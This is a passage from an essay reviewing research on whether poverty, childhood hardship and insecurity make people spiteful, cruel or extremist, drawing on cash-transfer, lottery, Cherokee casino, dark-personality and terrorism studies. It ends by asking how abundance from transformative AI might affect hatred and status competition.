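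Other accounts of cash transfers also attribute much of their effect to women's greater power. The policy note *Can Safety Nets Reduce Gender-Based Violence?* (2024) lists three ways transfers might work: less poverty and hunger, greater power for women, and stronger social ties. Only the first fits the claim that deprivation makes people cruel. J-PAL's *The impacts of economic interventions on intimate partner violence* likewise names both less stress over money and greater bargaining power for women. In two of the trials it covers, cash or food reduced violence in the home by 19% to 52%, while in three others cash helped only some women.

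Measurement is also a problem, because trials of this kind depend heavily on what people tell interviewers. *Spousal Disagreement in Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence in Kenya* (Haushofer, Ringdal and colleagues, 2020) examines how husbands' and wives' accounts differ. A woman who has just received money might also describe her marriage more favourably. But women in the same Kenyan villages who received nothing also reported less physical violence, by 0.16 standard deviations, which such a bias would not easily explain. Their own income does not explain it either. Husbands may have copied calmer neighbours, or some of the money may have reached other households.

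If hardship makes men violent, bad weather should increase violence among people who live off the land. In a thesis, Rahman combined weather records with 54 surveys from India, sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America. He found that physical violence between partners rose after unusually low rainfall in rural sub-Saharan Africa, after unusually high rainfall in another setting, and with temperature in most regions. Lost income may explain the African rainfall result, but the heat effect could come from bad harvests, discomfort, or both.

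### Why land could matter when prizes do not

The Namibian experiment and the lottery study measured different behaviour, so their results do not necessarily conflict. About a third of the herders destroyed an unnamed neighbour's money, in private and with no risk of punishment. Fewer than 4% of the Swedes in the lottery study had a conviction of any kind within seven years. Most spiteful people never commit a crime, so a prize could make many people a little less spiteful without changing the number who end up in court.

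The two studies also looked at different kinds of shortage. Poor soil affects everyone who grazes animals on it, while a lottery prize changes only one household's position. A herder who won 50 goats would still share poor pasture with his neighbours, and would now need more of it. If rivalry over something scarce makes people spiteful, enriching one person would do little to reduce spite, though enriching everyone might reduce it a lot. This would also explain why herd size mattered so little in Namibia. In Kenya, spouses were competing for money itself, so cash directly addressed the cause of their conflict.

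Long exposure to scarcity is another possible explanation. The herders had lived with their pasture for years, and many had probably grown up on similar land. If early hardship shapes character, as the mixed view holds, money received at 45 may come too late to change it. The Namibian experiment cannot separate the effects of present scarcity from those of lifelong scarcity.

Finally, scarcity may matter only when it is severe. Few people in Sweden risk losing their livelihood to a dry season, so a prize there adds more to people's comfort than to their chances of survival. But the poorest American winners, who have a thinner safety net than Swedes, were no less likely to go to prison if they won more. The Namibian gap may also be a fluke, since it comes from one small study. Rivalry over shared resources fits the results better than personal poverty does, but researchers would need to repeat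 the experiment in many more places to be confident of this explanation.

### From a moderate windfall to a world without want

None of these gains comes close to what transformative AI might bring. A Swedish prize of 1 million kronor (about $149,000) would provide roughly 60,000 kronor (about $9,000) a year for 20 years, which helps, but most winners still have to work. Only about 2,100 of the Swedish prizes exceeded $100,000, and only 20 exceeded $1 million. In their main American analysis, Cesarini and colleagues counted any prize above $1 million after tax as $1 million. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who never need to earn or worry about money again. But there is no sign that the effect appears at higher amounts. In Sweden, larger prizes were, if anything, estimated to increase crime.

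How much further wealth would reduce spite and violence depends on how scarcity contributes to them. If the cause is fear of ruin, most of the benefit should come as people escape the risk of losing everything, and wealth beyond that point should add almost nothing. Citizens of rich countries would then already have had most of the improvement that abundance can bring. If the cause is rivalry, the benefit could keep growing as long as people are competing over things that technology can make more plentiful, such as food or energy, but it would not extend to competition over things in fixed supply, such as rank.

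People in rich countries have not stopped harming strangers in the laboratory. Jeon and Mago report an online experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) with more than 400 Americans, in which some players could reduce another person's income for free and faced no risk of losing their own. About 11% did so when they knew nothing about the other person. In a different experiment without any risk of being harmed, Kessler and colleagues (2012) found 15.5%. Two other teams found 4% and none, in games where striking first would have disabled the opponent. The level clearly depends on the rules of the game, but a minority in some of these studies did harm that neither need nor fear can easily explain. (Many of the players will have had bills to pay, so these are not results from a world without want.)

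Wealth would also make spite easier to afford. Players in these games destroy less when it costs them more, and Jeon and Mago report that Masclet and Rebière (2023) found the same response with real money as with imaginary money. For a Namibian herder, 1 dollar was a fortieth of a day's wage, and herders on poor land, who had smaller herds on average, probably felt its loss at least as keenly as the others. They still destroyed more, which suggests that scarcity had strengthened the motive enough to outweigh the cost. Losing the same dollar would not deter a very rich person. Abundance could therefore weaken people's wish to harm others and still lead them to do more harm, if it reduced the deterrent effect of the cost even more.

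## Whether hardship in childhood builds a harsher character

The developmental hypothesis, a version of the mixed view, is that people who grow up amid violence, corruption or poverty become more willing to exploit and hurt others, and stay that way as adults even if their lives improve.

Psychologists give two explanations of how hardship in childhood could build a harsher character. The first is that children learn from what they see. Ingo Zettler, a psychologist at the University of Copenhagen, says in BBC Science Focus' *These are the countries with the darkest personalities, according to science* that people take their norms from those around them and use them to justify what they do. A boy whose neighbours all cheat on their taxes, for example, comes to see cheating as normal. The second explanation is that evolution has equipped children to adjust to their surroundings. Peter Jonason,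 an evolutionary psychologist at VIZJA University in Warsaw, argues that competing hard and taking risks helps people in a dangerous place, while selfishness brings little benefit where people are equal and considerate.

Both accounts explain exploitation better than they explain cruelty. A child who learns that others will cheat him has a reason to cheat first, but no reason to enjoy it. The hypothesis can explain spite or sadism only if people who harm others for advantage come to want the harm for its own sake.

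How soon abundance would soften people's characters depends on the age at which character becomes fixed. Jonason told BBC Science Focus that personality is largely fixed by about the age of ten. If so, even today's teenagers would keep the character they formed in childhood. If people keep adjusting throughout life, today's adults would soften too. Harsh societies would have more ruthless people in either case, so researchers need evidence about the age at which hardship affected them.

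### Dark traits in 183 countries

The largest study of the question is *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in dark personality across countries* (Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues, 2025). It used an online questionnaire, open to anyone, to measure the Dark Factor of Personality, or D, which is the common core of the dark traits. People high in D put their own gain first, however much it harms others, and hold beliefs that justify doing so. The item "My own pleasure is all that matters" measures selfishness, while another measures spite in the strict sense, by whether respondents would take a punch so that someone they disliked would receive two. A harsh society could therefore raise D by making people more selfish without making them more spiteful.

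The researchers had questionnaire answers from 1,791,542 people in 183 countries and from 144,576 people in the 50 American states. For each country and state, they built one index from figures on corruption, income inequality, poverty and homicide from 2000 to 2004, about 20 years before people answered the questionnaire. In both samples, people in places that scored worse on the index had higher D on average.

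The association was small. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *"Dark" personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality*, calls it moderate, but Zettler described it to BBC Science Focus as small though statistically significant. The number of respondents also makes the result sound firmer than it is, because everyone in a country has the same index score. The international analysis in effect compares 183 societies, and the 1.8 million answers mainly make each society's average more precise.

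Denmark, Finland and Sweden fit the pattern, with good conditions and low D, but many societies do not. Zambia had very low D despite harsh conditions, and Singapore had high D despite good ones. China, South Korea and Japan also scored high, although many of the high-scoring Asian countries had only middling conditions. Among American states, Nevada had the highest average D, followed by New York. Louisiana and Mississippi had lower scores than their poor conditions would predict.

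*Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the association was stronger among younger respondents, which supports the idea that childhood matters most. Someone who answered at 25 was a small child when the index was measured, while someone who answered at 60 was already about 40. If harsh conditions shape children more than adults, the index should predict the younger person's character better. But a country that was corrupt in 2002 is often corrupt today, so the stronger association may also be due to young people reacting more strongly to their present surroundings.

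### Did the conditions cause the traits?

The statistician Andrew Gelman criticised the study in a 2025 blog post, *Aversive statistical methods explain differences in "dark" publication in PNAS*. He finds the correlations plausible but objects to the claim that social conditions "explain" the differences, because the researchers used no method that could establish cause. He also faults them for adjusting for age and sex only in secondary checks. He doubts that D is a general trait, since people who behave badly in one setting often behave well in another.

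Zettler and his co-authors used old data on social conditions partly to guard against reverse causation, the possibility that ruthless people make a society corrupt. The time gap helps with the youngest respondents, who were children in 2002 and did not create that year's corruption. But their parents may have created it, and parents pass on both genes and habits. A society with many ruthless adults in 1980 could be corrupt in 2002 and have many ruthless adults in 2022, even if growing up amid corruption made nobody more ruthless.

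Migration is another possible explanation, because the researchers did not know how long respondents had lived where they were. *Regional Personality Differences in Great Britain* cites evidence that agreeable people are less inclined to leave their home towns. Places that attract many newcomers might therefore have higher D, regardless of how growing up there affects children.

The respondents were also self-selected. People who seek out a test of their dark traits may differ from their neighbours, for example by being richer or more urban. This matters most if the bias varies between countries, as it could if few people in some of them are online.

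Even honest answers may not mean the same thing everywhere. A commenter on Gelman's post pointed out that every country's average was below the midpoint of the scale, so the countries with the highest D are closest to the midpoint. People who answer carelessly or avoid strong statements also end up near the midpoint. That could help explain the high scores in East Asia, which other studies have not consistently found. Another commenter doubted that an item about how hard it is to see someone suffer means the same thing in a gated community as in a place where suffering is everywhere.

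Zettler concedes that his team observed only correlations and could not examine what happens when a society changes. He argues that small differences in D matter because people high in D are more prone to aggression, cheating and exploitation, and the harm adds up across a population. That is a good reason to care about a small effect if it is real. His team also found the same pattern with a different index, based on tax evasion, political fraud and other rule-breaking. The result is therefore less likely to depend on how they built the first index, but it is still only a correlation.

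Living conditions may also affect behavior without changing character. The economist Jonathan Schulz told BBC Science Focus that people in Morocco and the United States wanted to cooperate fairly at about the same rates. Moroccans were less likely to expect fairness from the other person, so they cooperated less to protect themselves. If answers to the D questionnaire partly reflect such expectations, some of what looks like a harsh character is caution that adults might drop once they had good reason to trust people.

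### Fast and slow lives

Jonason's version of the hypothesis draws on life-history theory, the part of biology that studies how organisms divide limited time and energy between growing, staying alive and reproducing. Mice, which usually die young, breed early and often, while elephants grow slowly and invest heavily in a few calves. Some psychologists apply this contrast to people. A child in a dangerous or unpredictable place may not live long, so evolution might favour a "fast" strategy of taking risks, having sex early and fighting for whatever is available now. On this view, dark traits are part of the fast strategy.

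The main objection is that the theory was built to explain differences between species, which natural selection produced over many generations. Differences between people need not have the same cause. A woman who has children early may have inherited that tendency from the same parents who gave her an unstable home, in which case the home did not cause it. Traits that go together across species also may not go together within a single species.

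Sadism seems to differ from other dark traits. In *Adaptiveness of dark personalities*, Međedović and Hromatko (2025) studied a representative sample of 690 Croatians. More psychopathic people had more children and had them earlier, as the theory predicts, but more sadistic people had fewer children and had them later. So even if a harsh childhood does push people towards a fast strategy, we have no reason to expect that to make them sadists. Horsten's (2023) thesis goes further and includes a study that treats the fast strategy and D as distinct.

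The theory has had mixed success in comparisons between countries. In *Towards an ecological model of the dark triad traits*, Jonason, Gruda and van Vugt (2025) used data from 11,504 people in 48 countries, many of them university students. These people had filled in a twelve-item questionnaire around 2016 on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a cynical, manipulative approach to other people). The researchers compared each country's average scores with its population density, ratio of men to women, life expectancy, natural disasters, disease outbreaks and income inequality in three periods. The first period was 2000 to 2004, when a typical student would have been about six.

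Harsh conditions were linked to darker traits in some cases and milder traits in others. Countries with a surplus of men during the respondents' childhoods had higher average narcissism, which the researchers attribute to men competing harder for partners. But countries with more infectious disease had lower Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Disease is a severe hardship, so this result contradicts any simple rule that hardship makes people ruthless. Dolan (2025) explains in *Scientists identify ecological factors that predict dark personality traits across 48 countries* that the researchers suggest groups threatened by disease need their members to follow rules and stick together. That may be true, but a theory that can explain both more and less ruthlessness under hardship gets little support from either result.

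Jonason and his co-authors call the study exploratory, and the number of comparisons is a good reason for caution. Six conditions, three periods and three traits give 54 possible links, not counting the effects of neighbouring countries, which they also examined. At the usual significance threshold, chance alone would produce two or three significant links. The questionnaire also did not measure spite or sadism.

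An earlier comparison gives even less support to the hope that abundance makes people kinder. *Milieu effects on the Dark Triad traits and their sex differences* (Jonason, 2022) found that countries with more income and education in the past had less narcissism but more Machiavellianism, and did not differ in psychopathy. It describes as "erratic" the evidence that changes in conditions during people's early lives affected their traits.

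Studies of individuals have more consistent results. *Resources, harshness, and unpredictability*, by Jonason, Icho and Ireland, presents three surveys of 1,403 people in total, in which people with darker traits were more likely to report an unpredictable childhood. But the respondents were adults describing their own pasts, and a resentful adult may remember an ordinary childhood as a bad one.

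### The Cherokee casino payments

In 1993, researchers in western North Carolina began the Great Smoky Mountains Study, a long-term survey of 1,420 children aged 9, 11 or 13, including 350 American Indian children. After the fourth round of interviews, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino and began sharing some of the profits among all its adult members, with no conditions. This gave the researchers an unusual chance to see what happens when children's families become richer. In *How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?*, Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018) estimate that the payments raised household income by about $3,500 a year, from an average of $22,781. Families expected the payments to be permanent.

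Akee and colleagues compared younger Cherokee children with older ones. The younger children, who were 9 or 11 when the survey began, lived with the extra money for four or two years, respectively, before turning 17. The older children, who were 13 when it began, were already 17 when the money came. The researchers then subtracted the same difference between younger and older children in the area who were not American Indian, to remove the effects of any change that affected all local children born in those years.

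By this measure, the payments raised the children's agreeableness by 0.27 standard deviations and reduced their symptoms of behavioural disorders by 0.23. The second estimate is imprecise, since the standard error in *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income* is consistent with a reduction anywhere from 0.03 to 0.43. Children who had been the least agreeable before the payments gained the most, though some of that gain may have occurred because extreme scores tend to move towards the average.

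The researchers' measure of agreeableness partly covered spite and cruelty. It combined parents' answers to ten questions, including whether the child was spiteful or vindictive and whether the child was cruel to animals. The others covered such things as bullying, losing one's temper and arguing. Because the answers were combined into a single score, a child who argued less could have scored as more agreeable without becoming less spiteful or cruel. The score is still better evidence about these motives than a count of arrests.

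Parents who have more money may also describe their children more kindly. Parents gave all the answers about personality, and the drop in behavioural symptoms appeared mainly in their reports. But in separate interviews, the children reported enjoying activities with their mothers more than before, which suggests that life at home had improved.

Akee and colleagues also tested for effects where there should have been none. At ages 12 and 13, before any payments, the younger Cherokee children were no more agreeable or better behaved than expected from the comparison groups. A check of children who were not American Indian was less reassuring, because the younger ones also scored higher on agreeableness than the older ones. The paper is inconsistent about whether this difference was statistically significant, but the main estimate subtracts it.

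The improvement seems to have come through the parents. They supervised their children more closely and argued with them less, and fewer described their relationship with each other as poor. Their employment and marital status did not change. Zettler describes a different route, in which children learn from a corrupt society to put themselves first, but the casino money did not make North Carolina less corrupt. If calmer homes were enough to make children kinder, hardship may do much of its damage by making parents tense and quarrelsome.

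The money reached the children in their early teens, which also counts against Jonason's claim that personality is largely fixed by ten. Their behaviour seems to have improved quickly. *Socioeconomic Changes and Adolescent Psychopathology in a Brazilian Birth Cohort Study* remarks on how fast their symptoms changed once their families left poverty. (In the paper's own Brazilian data, children who were poor from birth, or became poor by 11, had more conduct problems at 15 than children from families with consistently high incomes.) Such rapid change suggests that the teenagers were reacting to their present circumstances, and that their earlier years had not settled their character.

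It is less clear which children benefited. In an earlier analysis by Costello, Compton, Keeler and Angold, the average number of psychiatric symptoms among children whose families escaped poverty fell from 4.28 to 2.90, the level of children who had never been poor. According to *Annual Research Review*, symptoms stayed high among Cherokee children whose families remained poor, although the tribe paid those families too. Perhaps those families needed more money, or the families that escaped poverty had other advantages. Akee and colleagues found no consistent difference between children who had started out poor and those who had not.

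The developmental hypothesis also requires the effect to last, and the evidence for that is weakest. *Do natural experiments have an important future* describes a later follow-up in which the Cherokee children whose families had received the money had fewer convictions for minor offences as they grew up, and abused alcohol and cannabis less. But the payments were not linked to later behavioural disorders. With only 350 Cherokee children, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect on disorders that few adults have. Still, nobody has shown that the teenage fall in spite and bad temper lasted into adulthood.

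### Cash from birth

The Baby's First Years study, a randomised trial with much younger children, has found less. In 2018 and 2019, researchers recruited 1,000 American mothers with incomes below the poverty line, soon after they gave birth, and randomly assigned them to receive either $333 or $20 a month. After four years, with 891 still taking part, Yoshikawa and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on any of the four main outcomes, including social and emotional problems. Mothers' reports in the first three years had shown no effect on social and emotional development either.

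Later analyses of the same children have found small differences in their bodies rather than their conduct. *The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity* (Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and Duncan, 2026) found no difference in the main measures of brain activity at age four, though one exploratory measure was higher in the group that received more money. *Cash transfers to mothers with low income may slow biological aging*, from Duke University's population research institute (DUPRI, September 2026), reported a small effect on a marker of biological ageing.

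The payments may have been too small. CLASP (2025), an anti-poverty organisation, notes that the researchers did not adjust them for inflation or for the number of children in the family. One group received $313 a month ($3,756 a year) more than the other. This was similar in dollars to what the Cherokee families gained, but it bought much less because prices had risen by more than half since the late 1990s. AEI's *It's not surprising that no strings attached cash didn't help kids* adds that the government gave families unusually generous support during the pandemic, which may have made the trial's payments matter less.

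The Cherokee casino payments went to the whole tribe and seemed permanent to families, while the trial's payments were temporary and went to scattered households whose neighbours stayed as poor as before. A society made rich by machines would be more like the Cherokee case. If hardship harms children partly through rivalry with neighbours or parents' fear for the future, the Cherokee payments are the better guide to the effects of abundance, though they are a single case in one small community.

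Swedish evidence suggests that more money does little for children who are already secure. Akee and colleagues cite a study by Cesarini and others (2015), which found that lottery prizes did not improve children's health, schooling or skills, including the personality traits that army psychologists assessed in young men at about 18. Akee and colleagues point out that a prize comes only once and that Sweden's safety net already gives poor children decent health care and schooling. The army was also assessing whether the men would make good soldiers, not whether they were kind. Even so, the result fits the idea that money helps mainly by ending serious insecurity. If so, the dark traits that remain in the safest countries have other causes.

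The children's age limits what Baby's First Years can show so far. The Cherokee children improved as teenagers, and a difference in spite or cruelty might not be visible at four. The trial's *Household Income and Child Development in the First Years of Life* (2026) sets out plans for follow-ups at ages 6 and 8. The children will turn 18 in 2036 and 2037, so for at least a decade the trial cannot test whether money in early childhood makes kinder adults.

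## Whether safety reduces hatred and the wish to punish

The Cherokee payments seem to have helped children partly by making home life calmer, so the benefit may have come more from security than from money. The two usually go together, but a shopkeeper in a war zone may earn a good living and fear for his life every day, while a poor farmer in a peaceful valley may have no enemies. If fear makes people hate, peace and good policing would do more to reduce hatred than higher incomes would.

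### How fear could lead to cruelty

A frightened person has reason to think the worst of strangers, because mistaking an enemy for a friend can be fatal, while the opposite mistake usually does little harm. People who expect an attack also need allies, so they stay close to their own group and turn on members who question it. Harsh punishment appeals to them because they expect it to disable one enemy and scare off others. All of this is self-protection, and a person who wants an enemy jailed only for safety should lose interest once the enemy is harmless. But someone who has feared a group for years may still want it to suffer after the danger has passed.

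*Effects of anger and trigger identity on triggered displaced aggression* reports a small experiment in which researchers divided 82 students into arbitrary groups, provoked them all, and then subjected 40 of them to a further slight. Students slighted by a member of the other group saw much more hostile intent in it than those slighted by a member of their own (20.2 versus 12.7 on the researchers' scale), and they responded more aggressively. Among students who were not slighted again, the other person's group made almost no difference. However, the provocation made the students angry, and fear may work differently.

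Danger and economic hardship seem to affect hate crime differently. *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (Krueger and Malečková, 2003) reviews studies of hate crime and the economy, which mostly found no link. In New York City between 1987 and 1995, attacks on black people, Jews, Asians and gay people did not rise with unemployment. Across 543 German counties in the early 1990s, violence against foreigners was unrelated to unemployment once the researchers allowed for the difference between East and West. But hate crimes against Muslims in Western countries jump after Islamist terrorist attacks, according to *Reciprocal escalation of violent extremism* (Obaidi, Bergh and Dovidio, 2025). The jump may come from fear or from a wish for revenge on anyone who shares the attackers' religion. Either way, fewer terrorist attacks would mean fewer of these jumps.

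### Growing up safe

The most ambitious claim about safety is that it can change the values of whole societies. Inglehart (2007), in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values*, argues that people who grow up taking survival for granted give less priority to economic and physical security and more to autonomy, self-expression and the quality of life. They also become more tolerant of outsiders. Hostility to strangers is realistic when a tribe's land can barely feed it and another tribe moves in, but it no longer serves a purpose when there is plenty for everyone.

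On this account, people form their basic values when young and mostly keep them, so a society changes as one generation replaces another. Western Europeans born after the Second World War were the first to grow up where starvation was almost unknown. Their values had little effect on politics until they reached adulthood, around the time of the student protests of the late 1960s. Their elders went on putting economic security first.

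Inglehart cites evidence of this generational shift from as early as 1970. Much of the later evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which by 2011 had covered representative samples in 97 countries with almost 90% of the world's population (Inglehart and Welzel, 2011). In countries as different as Chile and Japan, tolerance and individual expression seem to have grown as life became more secure. Where order collapsed, as in Iraq after the American invasion, some people sought safety in their tribe or sect.

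Comparisons between countries cannot show that security caused the tolerance, because safe countries also tend to have more schooling, freer media and stronger courts. Critics have raised this objection to a related claim, that insecurity keeps people religious. They said its defenders had not shown the link among individuals, and pointed to the United States, which is rich but unusually devout. Others have questioned whether people in different countries understand the survey's questions the same way.

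Even if the thesis is right about tolerance, it may not apply to cruelty. The surveys measure acceptance of groups such as gay people and foreigners, and someone could accept both and still want criminals or political opponents to suffer. In the six-country survey about creating a hell, the wish for eternal punishment was about as common in Pakistan as in the United States and Britain, although Pakistan is much poorer and more dangerous. It was more common in China, where most people have become far more secure within a lifetime. Six online panels cannot settle the matter, but they show no sign that greater security in a country reduces the desire for retribution.

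The recent decline of democracy in rich countries is a harder problem for the thesis. Voters raised in some of the safest societies in history have turned to leaders who promise to protect them from outsiders and who show little patience with legal limits. Defenders reply that the thesis ties tolerance to security, so tolerance should fall when security does. *Hidden Tribes* (Hawkins, Yudkin and colleagues, 2018) lists stagnant wages, insecure jobs and the threat of terrorism among the causes of political division in the United States, and these could count as a loss of security.

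Hardly anyone in these countries fears starvation, so the reply has to treat disappointment and uncertainty as threats to survival, and both could be common even in a far richer society. The reply also makes the thesis harder to refute, since a researcher who looks for some kind of insecurity behind an outbreak of intolerance will usually find one. And if people keep the values they formed when young, adults who grew up secure should have stayed tolerant when times got worse. If they did not, present conditions matter more than the thesis allows.

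### Frightening people in experiments

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers decide who feels threatened. Obaidi and his co-authors recruited 349 non-Muslim and 245 Muslim Danes and told members of each group about the other group's hostility. First they told half of the non-Muslims that Muslims in Scandinavia had endorsed violence after learning that Danes and Swedes thought Islam was backward. The report was based on real findings, but the researchers embellished it with the rhetoric of anti-Muslim politicians. The non-Muslims who read it were more willing to endorse violence against Muslims than the other half, who read about something unrelated.

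The researchers then told half of the Muslims about this reaction, took the Muslims' response back to the non-Muslims, and finally returned to the Muslims. The non-Muslims' endorsement of violence rose again in the second round. The threat had no clear overall effect on the Muslims. The gap between threatened and unthreatened Muslims widened between rounds, but partly because the unthreatened ones became slightly more peaceful.

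These were small changes among people who mostly rejected violence. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average score in the first round was 2.3 for non-Muslims and 2.4 for Muslims. In each group, 56% dropped out before the second round, and those who returned may have been unusually interested in the conflict. The questions also asked about violence in defence of one's group, which a person can support without taking pleasure in anyone's pain. One item for Muslims, for example, began "If nothing else helps".

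A second experiment varied how much competition people saw between racial groups. *The effect of perceived interracial competition on psychological outcomes* reports that, among about 850 participants, those led to see strong competition perceived more discrimination (by 0.37 standard deviations) and more mistrust between races (by 0.23) than those led to see little. Mistrust could lead to hatred, but it may also be simple caution.

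Threat probably increases hostility to other groups, but by less than early research suggested. An older meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.40 to 0.45 between the two. Obaidi and colleagues assumed when planning their study that the true effect was about half as large, because published estimates may be inflated and effects in replications are often about half the original size.

The Danish experiment has a more basic limit as evidence about a safe future, because it added a threat to otherwise unchanged lives for only a few minutes. We can't infer from a rise in hostility after bad news how far hostility would fall if the bad news stopped for thirty years. Old hatreds might fade slowly or hardly at all. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people through the end of a real danger, such as a war or a terrorist campaign, and measure what they still wished on their former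 enemies.

### Comfortable extremists

If insecurity produces fanatics, violent extremists should come mainly from the most insecure parts of society. Krueger and Malečková tested a version of this idea using biographies of 129 dead fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement. Of the fighters whose living conditions they could establish, 28% had been poor, compared with 33% of Lebanese people of similar age, a gap that could be due to chance. More of the fighters than of their peers had reached at least secondary school (47% against 38%). In a comparison limited to Beirut and heavily Shiite districts, poor people were clearly less likely to be among the fighters.

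Other groups fit the pattern. Berrebi (2003), as summarised by Krueger and Malečková, found that Palestinian suicide bombers came from poor families less often than other Palestinians and were much more likely to have gone to college. The 27 members of a Jewish underground that attacked Palestinians in the early 1980s included engineers, teachers, a chemist and a combat pilot.

Armed groups choose their members, however, and may prefer educated ones. A Hamas leader complained of "hordes of young men" asking to go on suicide missions, and planners generally turned away anyone who was the only earner in his family. Poor men might therefore have been just as willing to kill but less likely to be picked. Opinion polls avoid this problem. In December 2001, 90% of Palestinian students supported armed attacks on Israeli targets, compared with 74% of the unemployed.

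These figures are evidence against poverty as a cause, but much weaker evidence about the effect of safety. Many of the Hezbollah fighters came from southern Lebanon, part of which Israel occupied, and the Palestinian poll took place during an uprising. A good income does not protect people from air strikes. A fairer test would study people who left peaceful countries to join a war.

*Transnational Terrorist Recruitment* (Brockmeyer, Joubert and colleagues, 2021) uses leaked Islamic State records on 3,965 foreign men who joined in 2013 and 2014. About 52% had a secondary education and 31% a university one, and in most countries they were better educated than the average worker. The paper also compares unemployment and recruitment across groups, such as school leavers in one country. On average, groups with higher unemployment did not send more recruits. In countries near Syria, an extra percentage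 point of unemployment went with about 15% more recruits, while in countries more than 2,500 miles away it went with about a fifth fewer. The researchers think unemployment made people more willing to go but less able to pay for a long journey. If so, hardship does push some people towards extremism, and comparisons that ignore the cost of joining will miss this effect. More money could also help people who already want to join make the journey.

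Reviews of research in rich democracies also find that social background matters little. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) combined 127 studies of who supports or commits political violence. Social background had some of the weakest associations, while psychological traits and predictors of ordinary crime, such as low self-control or delinquent friends, had some of the strongest. *Is radicalization a family issue?* finds that people from better-off families are less radical, but the correlation is only about 0.03, which would account for less than a thousandth of the variation in radicalism.

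This pattern favours the persistence view, since self-control is closer to a disposition than income is. But Wolfowicz and colleagues relied mostly on surveys taken at one time, which cannot show what came first. They also note that fewer than 1% of people with radical beliefs ever act on them, so the traits that lead some of them to attack may differ from the conditions that radicalised them.

### Secure and zealous Americans

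Most zealots never join an armed group, and in the United States many live comfortably. Hawkins and his co-authors surveyed 8,000 Americans in the winter of 2017–18 for More in Common, an organisation that studies political division, and sorted them into seven groups by their basic beliefs. Progressive Activists (8% of the population) are at one end and Devoted Conservatives (6%) are at the other. Both groups are unusually active in politics and feel cold towards activists on the other side.

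According to More in Common's *Profiles of the Hidden Tribes*, Progressive Activists have the highest levels of education and socioeconomic status, and they feel safer than any other group. About 40% of them reject the idea that the world is becoming more dangerous, compared with 14% of all Americans. Devoted Conservatives have some of the highest incomes and feel happier and more secure than most people. Yet 63% of them oppose political compromise, compared with 39% of Americans overall, and 88% support a ban on Muslim travellers, compared with 31%.

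The New York Times' *The rich white civil war* (2018), an opinion column about the survey, concludes that tribalism is "the fruit of privilege", because people under more stress have less attention for politics. The finding also counts against Althaus's suggestion that insecurity causes much of America's political bitterness. But a survey taken once cannot show that security made anyone zealous. Education may make people both richer and more political, and firm opinions are much weaker than fanatical conviction. The survey also did not measure whether anyone wanted their opponents to suffer.

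Poorer and more anxious Americans were no gentler. About a quarter of the Politically Disengaged, the survey's largest group at 26% of the population, said they had fairly often been unable to get food or medical care in the previous year. The group was the most likely to say that a real American must be white (20%, against 11% overall) and that people of other religions are morally inferior. Its members rarely vote or attend rallies, so they have less influence than the two zealous groups. Security may therefore reduce some kinds of prejudice while giving people more time and money for political hostility.

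Believing that the world is becoming more dangerous predicts intolerance in this survey better than comfort does. Among people who strongly agreed with this belief, 31% strongly favoured the ban on Muslims, compared with 10% of those who disagreed. Those who strongly agreed were also more than three times as likely to want a strong leader who breaks the rules. Fear may cause these opinions, or people who already dislike Muslims may find the world more frightening.

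### Threats to people who are safe

Defenders of the conditions view can reply that people who are physically safe may still feel threatened. Krueger and Malečková themselves suggest that terrorism is a response to political conditions and lasting feelings of indignity. A relief worker who interviewed nearly 250 Palestinian militants and their associates reported that more than half of the suicide bombers were refugees from what is now Israel, and that two were sons of millionaires. Money had not made up for what their families or their people had lost. Others may be comfortable but lack a sense of purpose, which a movement offers them by promising a great struggle.

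Psychologists distinguish realistic threats, such as violence or the loss of resources, from symbolic threats to a group's beliefs and way of life. Obaidi and colleagues report that symbolic threats often have as strong an effect on hostility as realistic ones. Similarly, the studies in *Investigating the role of group-based morality in extreme behavioral expressions of prejudice* linked the belief that a group is doing something morally wrong with the view that extreme acts against it are justified. The views of the two zealous groups in America are also consistent with symbolic threat. Devoted Conservatives feel that liberals are attacking traditional values, and 45% of Progressive Activists said they were "very" scared about where the country was heading.

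The reply is plausible, but it weakens the hope that safety will end hatred. Governments can reduce hunger and crime for everyone at once, but they can't do the same with symbolic threats, because a law that reassures people who fear for traditional marriage will alarm people who fear for gay rights. A fanatic may feel threatened by the existence of unbelievers, in which case he would feel safe only if there were none.

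### What AI could make safer

Transformative AI could remove many of the dangers Inglehart had in mind. If machines produced plenty and governments shared it out, nobody would need to fear destitution, and better medicine would take away much of the fear of early death. On his account, children who grew up in such a world would be more tolerant than their parents.

People would also have new things to fear. AI could help small groups make weapons and take away the work that makes many people feel useful. Some protections would frighten the people they don't cover. A country with a perfect defence against missiles would be safer, but its rivals would know that it could attack them without fear of retaliation.

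A state could also use AI to keep its citizens fed, healthy and under constant watch. Krueger and Malečková found that after they controlled for civil liberties, poor countries produced no more international terrorists than rich ones, while countries with fewer liberties produced more. If repression is the cause, people in a rich police state would still have a grievance even though they were well fed, but the state might catch more of those who tried to act on it.

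People can also feel threatened by enemies who pose no danger. Krueger and Malečková describe a model by the economist Edward Glaeser (2002) in which politicians spread hatred when it makes their policies more popular, whether or not their stories are true. The Danish volunteers reacted to a short text, and AI systems could write such texts for every voter, tailored to what each one fears most. The same systems could also truthfully tell each side that in the first round of the Danish study, the most common answer in both groups was the strongest possible rejection of violence.

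## Status competition when goods are plentiful

Competition over shared pasture explained the Namibian results better than poverty did. Machines could end competition over grass and water, but not over status, because not everyone can rank first. If people hurt rivals to get ahead of them, they may still want to do so when they are wealthy and safe.

### Why growth cannot multiply rank

Rank is the clearest example of a positional good, a good whose value comes from having more of it than others. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), but he used it more broadly than this. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs Hirsch's meaning as any scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed.

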